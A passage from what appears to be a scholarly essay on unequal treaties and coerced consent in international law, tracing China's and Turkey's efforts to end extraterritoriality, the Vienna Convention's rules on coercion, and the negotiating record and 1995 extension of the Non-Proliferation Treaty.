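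Western governments said they would give up their courts abroad once the local legal system met their standards. Japan rewrote its laws and renegotiated its treaties in the 1890s. Britain gave up its courts in Siam in 1909, the same year Siam ceded four Malay territories to it.

China had a harder time ending its unequal treaties. Several treaties of 1902 and 1903 made the end of extraterritoriality depend on Chinese legal reform, which left the foreign powers to judge when China had reformed enough. At the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, the Chinese delegation asked for the abolition of consular courts and the return of Kiaochow, a port that Germany had leased and Japan had occupied during the war. Lam (2023) reports in *Unequal Treaties* that the victorious powers rejected both requests and gave Germany's rights to Japan. Protests broke out in Beijing, and China refused to sign the peace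 treaty. Japan gave up Kiaochow after further talks, but the powers offered only a commission of inquiry into extraterritoriality. In 1926, the commission reported that it couldn't recommend immediate abolition.

In 1926 the Chinese government cancelled its 1865 treaty with Belgium. It relied on the doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus*, under which a treaty can lapse if the circumstances behind it change fundamentally. Belgium took the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which ordered temporary protection for Belgian interests in January 1927. China declined to take part, arguing that the dispute belonged before the Assembly of the League of Nations, which could advise members to reconsider treaties that had become "inapplicable". The two countries then negotiated a new treaty, so the court never ruled on whether a state could cancel an unequal one.

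China had reason to think other states got more lenient treatment. In 1870 Russia had repudiated the clauses of an 1856 treaty that kept its navy out of the Black Sea. The European powers responded with a protocol declaring that no state could release itself from a treaty without the other parties' agreement, and then agreed to the change Russia wanted.

Popular pressure achieved more for China than litigation did. Strikes, boycotts and the occupation of British concessions helped the Nationalist Party, which was fighting to reunify the country, recover several foreign enclaves between 1927 and 1931. China regained control of its tariffs in the same period. Extraterritoriality lasted until 1943, when Britain and the United States gave it up by treaty. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, presented this as an example of the principles for which the Allies were fighting. But Japan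 had by then conquered the main treaty ports and was handing the foreign concessions to a Chinese government it had installed, so Britain and the United States could no longer run their courts there.

Turkey had ended a similar system twenty years earlier. Under agreements called capitulations, foreigners in the Ottoman Empire answered to their own consuls. At the Lausanne peace conference of 1922–23, the Turkish delegate Ismet Pasha argued that the capitulations were not really treaties. The sultans had granted privileges without seeking any for their subjects in Europe, and in his view whoever grants a one-sided privilege may withdraw it. The other governments accepted abolition in the final treaty. China had also argued in 1919 that a lack of reciprocity entitled it to cancel its treaties, but Turkey made its argument after winning a war against Greece.

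Albert Putney, an American lawyer, wrote in 1927 that ending unequal treaties was still "a question of diplomacy, and to a large extent, a question of force". The record mostly supports him. Weaker states got out of these treaties once they became stronger or once the privileges the treaties granted lost their value. No international court ever released a weaker state from a treaty because the treaty was unequal.

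### Disputes over the Chinese account

Chinese governments have long taught this history as a "Century of Humiliation" in which China was the passive victim of foreigners. Some historians find this account too simple. Pär Cassel's *Grounds of Judgment* (2012) connects extraterritoriality with the Qing dynasty's own practice of placing Manchus and Chinese under different legal authorities. Michael Auslin's *Negotiating with Imperialism* (2004) presents Japanese officials as skilled bargainers who kept foreign merchants confined to a few places. The Qing court could also refuse foreign demands, as it did in 1899 when Italy demanded a lease on Sanmen Bay.

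Lam cites estimates that China signed anywhere from 500 to 1,356 unequal treaties, a range that suggests the people counting them used different definitions. He adds that Qing rulers saw their concessions to foreigners as acts of benevolence, and that Chinese nationalists only later came to see them as a sale of the country's sovereign rights.

These findings correct the picture of passive victims, but they don't show that the treaties were freely made. If Qing officials were used to separate courts, that helps explain why they did not resist this particular term very hard. But we can't infer from this what Britain would have done in 1842 if they had resisted harder.

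### The claim that unequal treaties are void

In the 1920s both of China's main parties called for abolishing all unequal treaties but defined them differently. The Nationalists listed the kinds of terms that made a treaty unequal, including leased territories, consular courts and foreign control of customs. The Communists defined an unequal treaty as one in which a party had used coercion and "unjust methods" to impose unequal obligations, so their definition depended on how the treaty was made as well as what it required.

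Both parties were impressed by the Soviet Union, which had offered in 1919 to give up Russia's privileges in China. It carried out most of that offer in a 1924 treaty but kept a valuable railway in Manchuria.

After the Communists won the civil war, the two governments' versions of the doctrine diverged. The People's Republic held that unequal treaties had never been valid, even those that drew borders, and therefore that Hong Kong had been Chinese territory under illegal occupation since 1842. The Soviet Union could not accept this, because it still held large areas that the Qing had ceded to the Russian tsars. In UN debates on the law of treaties, the Ukrainian Soviet republic proposed to invalidate three kinds of agreement:

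- "treaties of assistance" whose real purpose was to secure colonial rights in a less developed state
- agreements on military aid and bases that gave foreign forces almost unlimited privileges
- agreements forced on newly independent states as the price of their freedom

None of these covered treaties in which a state ceded land after losing a war, the kind Beijing most wanted to undo.

China did not always act on its doctrine. It left Hong Kong under British rule for decades because the colony was useful, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accused Mao Zedong of hypocrisy for it. In 1972 China persuaded the UN to remove Hong Kong and Macau from its list of colonies, arguing that they were Chinese territory lost through unequal treaties. Their removal also excluded them from the process that offered colonies independence. Yet China waited to take Hong Kong back until 1997, when Britain's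 99-year lease on most of the territory ran out. Lam reads this as implicit acceptance of a lease that China had called void.

Lam argues that China invokes the doctrine only for treaties in which it was the weaker party. He compares China's silence about other treaties with the 99-year lease of Hambantota port in Sri Lanka and with China's growing interest in overseas bases. This is good evidence about Chinese policy, but it has less bearing on whether the doctrine is sound, since a rule can be fair even if the state that promotes it applies it selectively.

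According to Craven, a Chinese list of unequal treaties from the late 1960s included the NPT and the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. China later joined the NPT as one of the five nuclear-weapon states, the group the treaty favours. The text had not changed, so if the treaty was unequal in 1968, it was still unequal when China joined.

### The Vienna Conference

In 1968 and 1969, more than a hundred governments met in Vienna to turn the rules on treaties into a convention. Taiwan's government held China's seat, so the People's Republic could not argue for its version of the unequal treaties doctrine. The League of Nations and then the UN Charter had restricted the use of force, so lawyers could treat forced agreements between states more like forced contracts between people. The delegates largely agreed that a treaty obtained by unlawful force should be void, but they disagreed about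 what counted as force.

Nineteen states, most of them in Africa and Asia, proposed that "force" should include economic or political pressure. A newly independent country that depended on one buyer for its exports or one donor for its budget had more to fear from a boycott or a cut in aid than from a military attack. Western governments objected that the phrase was too vague and would let states escape almost any agreement they regretted. The sponsors eventually decided not to press the amendment to a vote, and the conference adopted a separate declaration.

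In the declaration (United Nations, 1969), the conference "solemnly condemns" the use of military, political or economic pressure to coerce a state into a treaty in violation of sovereign equality and freedom of consent. It also deplores that states have sometimes had to make treaties under such pressure. But the delegates attached the declaration to the conference's Final Act, a record of its proceedings, and left it out of the convention. They did not say that economic pressure makes a treaty void, or give any court the power to decide whether a state had suffered it.

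A year later, the United Nations General Assembly used similar language in its *1970 Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970), recalling a duty to refrain from economic and political coercion aimed against a state's independence or territorial integrity. A government under pressure can quote both declarations, and its critics can't easily dismiss them as the complaints of a few weak states. But to get out of the treaty, the government still has to find a rule in the convention that allows it.

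### What the convention provides

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains two rules on coercion. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if another party obtained it by threats or acts against the state's representative. Threats to expose a scandal or hurt the representative's family would count, even if they did not endanger the country.

Article 52 covers pressure on the state as a whole. It makes a treaty void if it was procured by a threat or use of force that the UN Charter forbids. AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that consult on legal questions, published a commentary on the draft convention that supported this rule as necessary to protect "the weak and undefended".

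Article 53 voids any treaty whose content, when the treaty was made, conflicted with a peremptory norm, which is a rule that no state may opt out of. An agreement to invade a third country would be void even if both governments signed it willingly. Harsh or lopsided terms do not by themselves violate a peremptory norm.

Article 62 contains the modern version of the doctrine that China used against Belgium. It lets a state end a treaty if circumstances have changed in a way the parties did not foresee, provided that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent and that the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. The rule doesn't apply to treaties that fix a boundary. It offers little help against a treaty that was unequal from the start, because nothing has changed. The Swiss lawyer Lucius Caflisch thought it might apply if later events made an equal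 treaty unequal. The country that built its power stations around a single supplier's fuel might try this argument, but its dependence would have grown while its duties under the treaty stayed the same.

| Article | What makes the treaty vulnerable | Would economic pressure be enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | Threats or acts against the state's representative | Only if aimed at the representative personally |
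| 52 | Unlawful threat or use of force against the state | No |
| 53 | Conflict with a rule from which no state may opt out | No |
| 62 | Unforeseen change that radically transforms the remaining duties | No |

Article 45 sets out when a state loses its right to object to a treaty. A government that discovers its partner deceived it, but keeps following the treaty without objecting, can no longer plead fraud. The same applies to error, to the corruption of its negotiator and to a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 45 does not cover Articles 51, 52 and 53, so a state that signed under an unlawful threat of force can object decades later, even if it has obeyed the treaty throughout.

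This omission makes sense, because a government that signed under threat can stay silent out of fear of the same power. If the state later decides that it likes the terms, it can agree to them again once the threat has gone. Defenders of the NPT therefore have reason to be careful when they cite fifty years of compliance as proof of consent. Lawyers don't accept that years of compliance make a treaty imposed by unlawful force valid, and it is hard to see why compliance should make a treaty morally legitimate when it was obtained through other serious pressure that never stopped.

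Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state whose consent to a multilateral treaty is void because of coercion has no duties under that treaty to any other party, including those that took no part in the coercion. Philosophers who think consent can be valid towards one recipient and invalid towards another might want the state to remain bound to the innocent parties. The convention gives those parties less. It protects acts they carried out in good faith before anyone challenged the treaty, and it denies the coercing state that protection.

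### Peace treaties

Article 52 voids treaties obtained by force only if the force violates the Charter. Without this limit, the agreements that the Allies imposed on the defeated Axis states after the Second World War would be void. Article 75 adds that the convention does not affect an aggressor's obligations arising from lawful measures against it. Terms that a victim of aggression imposes on a defeated attacker can therefore be binding, although the attacker may have been as desperate when it signed as a state coerced by unlawful force.

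The British lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht had prepared the ground for this in the 1920s by arguing that lawful and just compulsion is law enforcement, and so does not count as duress. His argument resembles Wertheimer's view that a police officer who orders a robber to drop his gun is not coercing him. The weakness of Lauterpacht's argument is that someone has to decide which state is enforcing the law. Most governments that go to war say they are defending themselves, so a small state may have to disprove its attacker's claim before it can show that the treaty is void.

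A treaty imposed by a victorious aggressor is void, which revives Wheaton's worry about endless wars. The international lawyer Julius Stone found it outrageous that a victim should be bound by an aggressor's terms, but he could see no way for the law to defeat every victor at the moment of victory. The modern rule accepts the risk of endless wars to deny aggressors any legal title to what they take. This tradeoff seems reasonable, because upholding such treaties would make every successful invasion more profitable.

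The Vienna Convention's rule against coerced treaties is not retroactive, so it doesn't apply to the 1842 Treaty of Nanking. Lawyers generally judge an old treaty by the law in force when it was made, and in 1842 war was a lawful way to pursue a claim. Voiding all imposed treaties would also risk many territorial disputes, because many borders rest on them.

### Proving a threat

The International Court of Justice considered the new rule in 1973, in the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* case. Iceland depended on fishing, and in 1958 it had claimed exclusive fishing rights up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. British warships protected trawlers that ignored the new limit. In a 1961 agreement, Britain accepted the 12 miles, and Iceland agreed that either side could ask the court to settle a dispute over any further extension. When Iceland extended its zone to 50 miles in 1972, Britain sued. Iceland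 refused to appear but wrote to the court that it had made the 1961 agreement in very difficult circumstances, while the Royal Navy was using force against its fishing limit.

The judges said there was "little doubt" that an agreement made under the threat or use of force is void. They declined to apply the rule because Iceland had made a vague accusation without evidence. Craven reads the judgment as requiring clear proof of something more than warships off the coast. The court also rejected an argument based on changed circumstances, because any improvement in fishing methods since 1961 had not radically transformed Iceland's duty to let the court hear the dispute.

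The Mexican judge, Luis Padilla Nervo, dissented. He thought a great power's navy could put pressure on a small country by its presence alone, and that some pressures are real even though no document records them. This seems true, and it describes Japan in 1854 very well. But if the presence of a stronger navy were enough to invalidate a treaty, a maritime power could hardly make a binding one with any coastal state near its patrols. Two facts also weakened Iceland's case. It had obtained the 12-mile limit it wanted, and it stayed away from the Court, the only body that could have examined the evidence.

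The ruling puts the burden of proof on the state least likely to have evidence, because careful governments don't write down their threats and a frightened government may avoid recording that it gave in.

### Whether lawyers can measure inequality

Caflisch was among the lawyers who rejected the doctrine of unequal treaties because no standard exists for how much inequality is too much. He added that one agreement's imbalance may offset the opposite imbalance in another. He considered whether very lopsided terms should create a presumption that a state had not agreed freely, since no reasonable state would accept them, but decided against it. He concluded that "unequal treaty" is a political argument with no legal standing.

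Craven notes that lawyers who dismiss the doctrine often contradict themselves, arguing both that inequality is everywhere and can't be remedied, and that the ban on force has already remedied it. He also thinks Caflisch's scepticism would weaken the case for enforcing treaties in general. If we can't tell whether treaties are equal, we have no ground for assuming that most of them serve both sides, and that assumption is a large part of why enforcing them seems fair. He therefore worries that equal standing under a treaty can disguise imposed terms.

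Lawyers disagree partly because they mean different things by consent. Gerald Fitzmaurice, who worked on an early draft of the convention, wrote that "the reality of consent" on each side was essential to a valid treaty. Ian Sinclair, another British lawyer, treated consent as the formal act of signing, ratifying or acceding, and thought that forcing a state to sign was a separate wrong that did not undo its consent. He feared that allowing economic pressure to void a treaty would put at risk any treaty between a rich country and a poor one. Craven, in *The Ends of Consent*, suggests that these formal acts help create the impression of a legal world that states have freely chosen.

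Caflisch is right that a judge would struggle to total up everything two states have given each other. That is a good reason for courts not to strike down treaties for imbalance alone, but it doesn't justify abandoning the idea of unequal treaties, because some inequalities are obvious without any calculation. British consuls tried British subjects in China, for example, while Chinese consuls had no such power in Britain. The text of the NPT also plainly divides states into two classes, though it doesn't establish whether the difference is justified.

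A general demand for reciprocity would also condemn treaties that few people object to. In 1951 the International Court of Justice said that parties to the Genocide Convention have no individual advantages to balance, because they are pursuing a common purpose. Parties to the NPT share the aim of preventing nuclear war, which makes an exact balance seem less important, but they also exchange promises about weapons, technology and disarmament. A non-nuclear-weapon state can therefore support the common purpose and still complain that others have not kept their promises.

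### Agreements made under tariff threats

The United States revived the question of economic pressure in 2025, when it imposed or threatened steep tariffs on most of its trading partners and then negotiated lower rates with many of them in return for concessions. The European Commission described its July 2025 deal as a political agreement that was not legally binding. If that is right, there is no treaty to invalidate. But Malaysia and Cambodia signed detailed trade agreements that October.

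Even where there is a treaty, the rules on coercion don't cover a tariff threat. The threat is aimed at a country's exporters, so Article 51 doesn't apply unless someone also threatens the negotiator. Article 52 doesn't apply either, because a tariff isn't the kind of force that the delegates in Vienna agreed to include in it. A partner could say that the United States had done what the 1969 declaration condemns, but the partner would still be bound by the treaty.

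In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise the president to impose them. A government that had made concessions to avoid those tariffs might feel cheated, but the ruling does not void its treaty, because Article 52 requires the threat to violate the UN Charter, not just an American statute. Article 62 offers little more help. The concessions may have become a bad bargain, but the duty to buy certain goods or open a certain market is no heavier than before.

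By Wertheimer's tests, a small country's trade agreement with the United States could be coerced even though it is legally valid. Members of the World Trade Organization have promised one another not to raise many of their tariffs above agreed ceilings. A member that threatens to break that promise unless its partner makes new concessions is threatening to leave the partner worse off than it has a right to be. Whether the partner had a reasonable alternative depends on its circumstances. The European Union has a large market of its own and could have retaliated, but a small country that sells a third of its exports to the United States might have had no choice except to sign.

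### From validity to legitimacy

Lawyers have good reasons to keep the list of defects short, since governments need to know which promises they can rely on and judges are badly placed to decide how much economic pressure is too much. These reasons support a state treating a doubtful treaty as binding while it tries to change it, but they don't show that the state agreed in a way that removes its complaint. Wheaton, for example, argued that imposed treaties were binding because peace required it, and did not claim that the defeated side had chosen freely.

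Someone who argues that the NPT is legitimate because its parties consented, and cites their ratifications as proof, is therefore using "consent" in two senses. Ratification is consent in Sinclair's sense, which a state can give under a great deal of pressure. But the argument for legitimacy works only if the parties gave consent for which they can fairly be held responsible. A government that ratified because a larger ally threatened to stop buying its sugar would have consented in the first sense, but perhaps not in the second.

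The British lawyer James Brierly defended the narrow legal rules but accepted that some valid treaties are oppressive. He said the remedy was political because courts could not revise treaties without ceasing to uphold them. But a political remedy needs the agreement of the states that benefit from the treaty. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto an amendment, so a dissatisfied party cannot get the treaty amended without the consent of the governments it is complaining about.

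## The negotiating record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

While the NPT was being negotiated, a government that disliked its proposed terms could ask for better ones or stay out. The record from 1965 to 1968 documents much of what governments asked for, what they got, and what they feared would happen if they refused.

### The demand for balanced obligations

Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, when only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had them. The superpowers did little about it for several years. Egeland (2017) explains in *The Road to Prohibition* that the United States was planning a joint NATO nuclear force, which such a treaty would have obstructed. The superpowers changed their minds after China's first nuclear test in October 1964 because they feared that other Asian states would follow.

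The non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War alliance, soon set out what they wanted in return. In 1965 they got the UN General Assembly to adopt five principles for the treaty. One called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Another described the treaty as a step towards general disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular. A few months later Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told the Senate he was surprised that non-nuclear states seemed less interested in guarantees of their own safety than in seeing the nuclear powers disarm.

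The United States wanted to keep disarmament separate from the non-proliferation treaty. Its draft of August 1965 contained no commitment to disarm. Hamidi (2019), in *Law as discursive resource*, quotes the chief American negotiator, William Foster, as saying that neither disarmament nor the treaty should wait for the other. Foster had reason to fear delay, but under his plan the other states would have given up their main bargaining chip before they knew what they would get for it.

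### A draft by two governments

The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee negotiated the treaty in Geneva, with the United States and the Soviet Union as its permanent co-chairmen. Eight members were non-aligned, among them Brazil, India, Mexico and Sweden. France refused to attend and China was not a member, so two of the five states that the treaty would favour had no part in writing it.

The chairmen negotiated the text in private and presented it on 24 August 1967 as two separate but identical drafts. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents, includes the text. The chairmen left the article on inspections blank because they could not agree on it, and mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. A British diplomat who discussed the draft with the Americans the day before it was presented expected a "free-for-all"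 once other governments raised their objections.

The dispute over inspections mainly concerned America's allies. Euratom, the nuclear agency of six Western European states, already inspected its members' civilian plants, and those states did not want the IAEA to inspect the plants as well. Soviet diplomats suspected that NATO members who inspected one another could cheat. In January 1968 Moscow accepted wording that let Euratom's members negotiate a joint agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA would use Euratom's inspections, provided it could satisfy itself that nobody was diverting material to weapons.

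The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), in a once-confidential history of its work under President Johnson, admits that many of the other delegations meanwhile "became resentful at being kept in Geneva" with nothing to negotiate. In December the chairmen left those delegations' papers out of the committee's report to prevent the General Assembly from debating them too early. But the non-nuclear states had some power. When 21 countries proposed a conference of non-nuclear states for March 1968, the superpowers could only delay it until August.

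### What other governments won and lost

The chairmen presented a complete draft on 18 January 1968. They had accepted several changes by then, and they accepted a few more that spring.

| What governments asked for | Who asked | What the chairmen did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate article on disarmament | Mexico and other non-aligned states | Accepted it as Article VI, a duty to negotiate |
| Specific disarmament steps, such as ending production of material for bombs | India, West Germany, Spain | Refused |
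| A right to make nuclear explosives for civil engineering | Brazil, India | Refused, but promised in Article V to share the benefits |
| Regular conferences to review the treaty | Sweden, West Germany, Romania, Spain | Accepted one after five years, and later ones if a majority asked |
| A limit on the treaty's duration | Italy, West Germany | Accepted 25 years, followed by a conference on extending it |
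| A role for Euratom in inspections | Euratom's members | Accepted a joint agreement with the IAEA |

Article VI was the non-aligned states' main achievement, but its wording is weak. As Egeland points out, the parties promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament, not to complete them. Officials from non-nuclear states privately admitted that they did not expect it to lead to disarmament. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat at the talks, later wrote that disarmament had been "a question of principle more than a question of security". Egeland thinks that Article VI and the treaty's 25-year limit allowed these states to describe themselves as "equal in waiting", in a hierarchy that would not last. If the hierarchy did last, they could raise their complaints at the review conferences.

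The non-nuclear states did worse on peaceful technology. Both superpowers then thought that nuclear explosions might be useful for large construction projects, and Brazil and India wanted to be able to make the devices themselves. The chairmen refused because such a device is also a bomb. Instead, Article V promised that the nuclear powers would carry out explosions for others at a price that excluded the cost of research. This promise lost its value when the United States later gave up on such explosions. The Brazilian ambassador complained that the treaty would put his country "under a technological freeze for 25 years".

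Christiano's account of bargaining predicted that the terms would favour whichever side would lose less if negotiations failed, and the record partly supports this. West Germany and its Euratom partners could have wrecked the treaty by staying out, and they won precise changes on inspections and duration. Most non-aligned states could not have built a bomb anyway, so their refusal was less of a threat, and they got a duty to negotiate with no deadline. But the superpowers also badly wanted most of the world to join, which gave even weak states some influence if they acted together.

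### The General Assembly vote

The superpowers wanted the General Assembly to approve the treaty before the August conference could make demands they would not accept. In early May 1968 they introduced a resolution endorsing the treaty with 27 other sponsors, only two of them black African states and none Latin American. On 13 May American and Soviet diplomats estimated that only 60 to 80 of the UN's 124 members would support the resolution as it stood.

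Two days later they decided to make "cosmetic changes" to the resolution and the treaty, to win votes without affecting the substance. Mexico had been circulating its own amendments. American diplomats feared that accepting any of them would "open the floodgates". When one diplomat argued this in New York, the Chilean delegate accused him of making "arguments of authority". Mexico refused to drop its amendments but agreed not to submit them formally, and the chairmen then adopted parts of them. In Article IV, for example, a right to take part in exchanges of nuclear information became a duty on every party to facilitate exchanges of equipment and materials as well.

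The National Security Archive's collection treats these changes as real concessions, whereas the Americans and Soviets at the time considered them cosmetic. Both views are partly right. Washington gave up wording it had wanted to keep, but it had to do little beyond what it already intended.

The revised resolution commended the treaty instead of endorsing it. It gained 20 more sponsors, including 13 Latin American states, and passed on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The American disarmament agency's history attributes the four votes against, from Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia, to Chinese influence, but American officials had an obvious motive for believing that no state opposed the treaty for its own reasons.

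The 95 votes are weak evidence of consent because a vote to commend the treaty did not commit a state to join it. Israel voted in favour and has never joined. South Africa agreed to support the resolution without promising to sign the treaty. Japan voted for the resolution but declined to sponsor it because the government did not want to seem to have stopped asking for changes.

### Security guarantees

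A state that gives up nuclear weapons might reasonably ask others to promise not to use them against it. The treaty contains no such promise because the superpowers could not agree on how to word it. The Soviet Union would make it only to states that had no nuclear weapons on their territory, which excluded West Germany, where American weapons were stationed. The United States was willing to make it to any non-nuclear party that was not taking part in an attack backed by a nuclear power. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked even this version, because it might set a precedent for further limits on their options.

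A week after the Assembly vote, the Security Council adopted a resolution on nuclear attacks against non-nuclear states by ten votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstaining. It recognised that the council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately if such an attack occurred. But any permanent member could veto that action, even if it was the attacker. In its own history, the disarmament agency concedes that these guarantees "added nothing to existing obligations under the U.N. Charter".

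### States that wanted their neighbours to hold back

Many states stood to gain from the treaty because it would stop their neighbours from building bombs. American officials relied on this in April 1968, when they planned to isolate India and other countries close to building a bomb so that those countries would not influence the "overwhelming majority" with no prospect of one.

Nigeria still disliked parts of the text but decided that it was the best treaty available, and that African states should sign it to keep their continent free of nuclear weapons. Ghana, Kenya and others were angry that the United States was pressing them to endorse a treaty that South Africa, the one African country close to a bomb, was not prepared to sign. The Americans replied that African support would make it harder for South Africa to oppose the treaty. This reply contained no threat, and the agency's history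 mentions no penalty for African governments that refused.

Other states made their restraint depend on a rival's. Japanese diplomats reported that Pakistan would definitely not sign unless India did, and Rusk expected Argentina and Chile to delay because Brazil was delaying. Hobbes would have accepted such conditions, and they are good evidence that the states saw the treaty as an exchange with each other as well as with the great powers.

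Egeland quotes an ambassador from a non-aligned country who said that very few states joined because of immediate security concerns. This is plausible for countries with no nuclear-capable neighbour, which gave up little by joining and could hope for civilian technology in return.

### Allies under pressure

West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to produce nuclear weapons. According to the History News Network's *Documents show that JFK was worried that Germany might build nukes*, President Kennedy once privately threatened to consider "hauling out" American forces from Western Europe if it broke that pledge. An American background paper, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), said that the Germans saw little benefit in the treaty but knew the pressure to sign would be "tremendous". The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* reports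 that many West Germans believed their country had no real choice.

West Germany nevertheless bargained well. Besides the 25-year limit and the arrangement for Euratom, it obtained assurances that the treaty would not disturb NATO's nuclear planning, and Johnson reaffirmed America's security guarantees on the day the treaty opened for signature. In July 1968 he joked that the Germans "had practically written the Treaty". The Soviet negotiator had told Foster privately that Moscow would not ratify until West Germany did. This put more pressure on the West German government but also made its signature more valuable.

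The West German government was divided and delayed signing the treaty for 17 months. In April 1969 Thomas Hughes (1969), the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, judged that domestic politics before the coming election were beginning to outweigh the international pressure. Willy Brandt, who had supported the treaty as foreign minister, became chancellor after the election, and his government signed on 28 November. At the ceremony, according to the Wilson Center (1969), the American secretary of state said that the UN Charter gave no country a right to intervene unilaterally by force in West Germany. West German critics of the treaty had feared that Moscow would claim such a right.

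Olsaretti's test would probably give different results for Brandt and his predecessor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger. Kiesinger saw serious problems with the treaty but thought West Germany should behave as a "good ally". If he had signed because he saw no acceptable alternative, his choice would not have been voluntary. Brandt faced much the same pressure but had his own reasons for signing.

South Korea had less room to bargain. It signed in July 1968 but didn't ratify until April 1975, after it had begun a secret weapons programme. By then it was seeking Canadian reactors and American loans for its nuclear power stations, and both governments pressed it to ratify. It also depended on American troops for its defence against North Korea, so it would hardly have needed an explicit threat to know what it could lose by refusing.

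In October 1968 a Japanese official told the American ambassador that the Soviet Union was "bringing heavy pressure" on Japan to sign the treaty and had warned that a Japanese bomb would be a serious security concern. The warning might have been a threat or simply a statement of how the Soviet Union saw its interests. Japan did not sign until 1970 or ratify until 1976, so the pressure left it some choice.

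In one case, American officials considered applying pressure and decided against it. Belgium feared that Euratom countries would lose their nuclear fuel supplies if their talks with the IAEA failed. The US disarmament agency wanted to send Euratom a letter hinting that future supplies might depend on an agreement. The Atomic Energy Commission had the hint removed because it thought it would make an agreement less likely.

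### States that stayed out

India received the clearest documented threat. In December 1967 the Canadian high commissioner told the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, that if India did not sign, Canada's parliament would probably demand a review of Canada's economic aid to India and the two countries' nuclear cooperation. Gandhi said she had considered this, but that with China and Pakistan nearby she had to keep open the option of building a bomb, and India did not sign. The warning was a threat on a predictive baseline, which compares the outcome with what India could otherwise expect, but not on a moral baseline, which compares it with what India was entitled to, if Canada owed India nothing.

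The United States tried what the disarmament agency's history calls a "hard-sell" approach to India. In February 1968 the US ambassador, Chester Bowles, read the Indian foreign secretary a long statement on why signing would be in India's interest. Washington expected India to give in once it was isolated. Instead, an Indian cabinet committee decided in April not to sign the treaty as it stood.

Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Pakistan and Spain also refused to sign. Brazil's foreign minister had publicly promised to impede the treaty but privately told Rusk that he would not campaign against it. France said that it would not sign but would behave as the parties did. Most of these countries were large or had nuclear programmes, so their example doesn't show what would have happened to a small, poor state that refused. Tanzania and Zambia are more helpful examples, because neither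 could build a bomb or hope to influence the great powers, and both stayed out until 1991. Even poor countries could therefore refuse, at least if they did not depend on a superpower for their defence.

### What the archives leave out

Most of this evidence comes from American files, which are incomplete. The National Security Archive's editors say they searched a narrow set of State Department papers, with little from the White House or the disarmament agency. American diplomats learned of Soviet pressure on Japan from a Japanese official, but they could not record what Moscow said to Poland or Bulgaria.

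Motives are harder to establish than pressure. Gandhi told the Canadians that India needed a nuclear option because of China and Pakistan, but the disarmament agency thought her cabinet had refused for domestic political reasons. Both explanations may be true, but ministers suit their explanations to the listener, and a foreign policy reason sounds better to a foreign diplomat than a fear of losing votes.

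Even complete archives could not settle whether the treaty is legitimate. Suppose a historian found a cable in which the United States threatened to cut off Ghana's aid unless it signed. The cable would show that the threat was made, but not whether Ghana had a right to the aid or how much its promise to other African states should count.

### The extension of 1995

The treaty entered into force in 1970. In April 1995, 25 years later, its parties met in New York to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Under Article X, a majority could decide for everyone. This complicates the claim that no state was outvoted, although each state had accepted the rule when it joined and could still withdraw from the treaty.

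The nuclear-weapon states wanted an indefinite extension and offered concessions in return. The Security Council had already adopted a new resolution on assurances for non-nuclear parties. The conference agreed on a stronger review process and on principles and objectives that included completing a nuclear test ban by 1996. Tannenwald (2013), in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, says that these principles specified for the first time that the treaty's goal was to eliminate nuclear weapons and not just to negotiate about them. Egypt, Syria and other Arab states had refused to accept a permanent treaty unless Israel joined it, but they settled for a resolution calling on every state in the Middle East to join.

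The United States sent envoys to dozens of capitals to argue for indefinite extension, often bypassing the diplomats who would attend the conference. Venezuela's delegate, Adolfo Taylhardat, had supported a 25-year extension and resigned when his government changed its position. His resignation suggests that the lobbying had an effect, but it does not show whether the United States persuaded the Venezuelan government or frightened it.

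Canada had already collected more than a hundred sponsors for indefinite extension, a majority of the parties. Opponents could therefore either force a vote they would lose or accept the package of promises. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty without a vote, in a decision stating that a majority existed for doing so. Several delegations recorded their disagreement afterwards. Avoiding a vote prevented an open split, but it means we can't tell how many governments really wanted a permanent treaty.

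The consent given in 1995 was in some ways better than that of 1968. Governments had 25 years' experience of the treaty, all parties could take part in the decision, and the objectors had won something. But they gave up the leverage that another renewal date would have given them. The nuclear-weapon states did not keep all their later promises. In 2000 they accepted thirteen steps towards disarmament, but Tannenwald reports that at the 2005 review conference they refused to acknowledge any obligation to carry them out. Israel is still outside the treaty. Broken promises give the states that accepted the 1995 package a new complaint, but they don't show that the consent was invalid.

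### Bargain, collusion or apartheid

Many diplomats describe the NPT as a grand bargain between its two classes of states. According to Egeland, the historian Roland Popp thinks that people invented this description afterwards and that the superpowers were pursuing narrow Cold War aims. Egeland accepts that the superpowers wanted the treaty for their own reasons, but argues that they deliberately worded it so that non-aligned states could read it as a bargain, and Johnson described it that way when it opened for signature.

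The record supports Egeland on this point. The non-aligned states asked for a balance of obligations in 1965, before there was an agreed text, so they did not invent the idea later. It is less clear that the bargain was good for them. They accepted a definite obligation not to acquire nuclear weapons and got an open-ended duty to negotiate disarmament in return, though some also gained from their neighbours' restraint.

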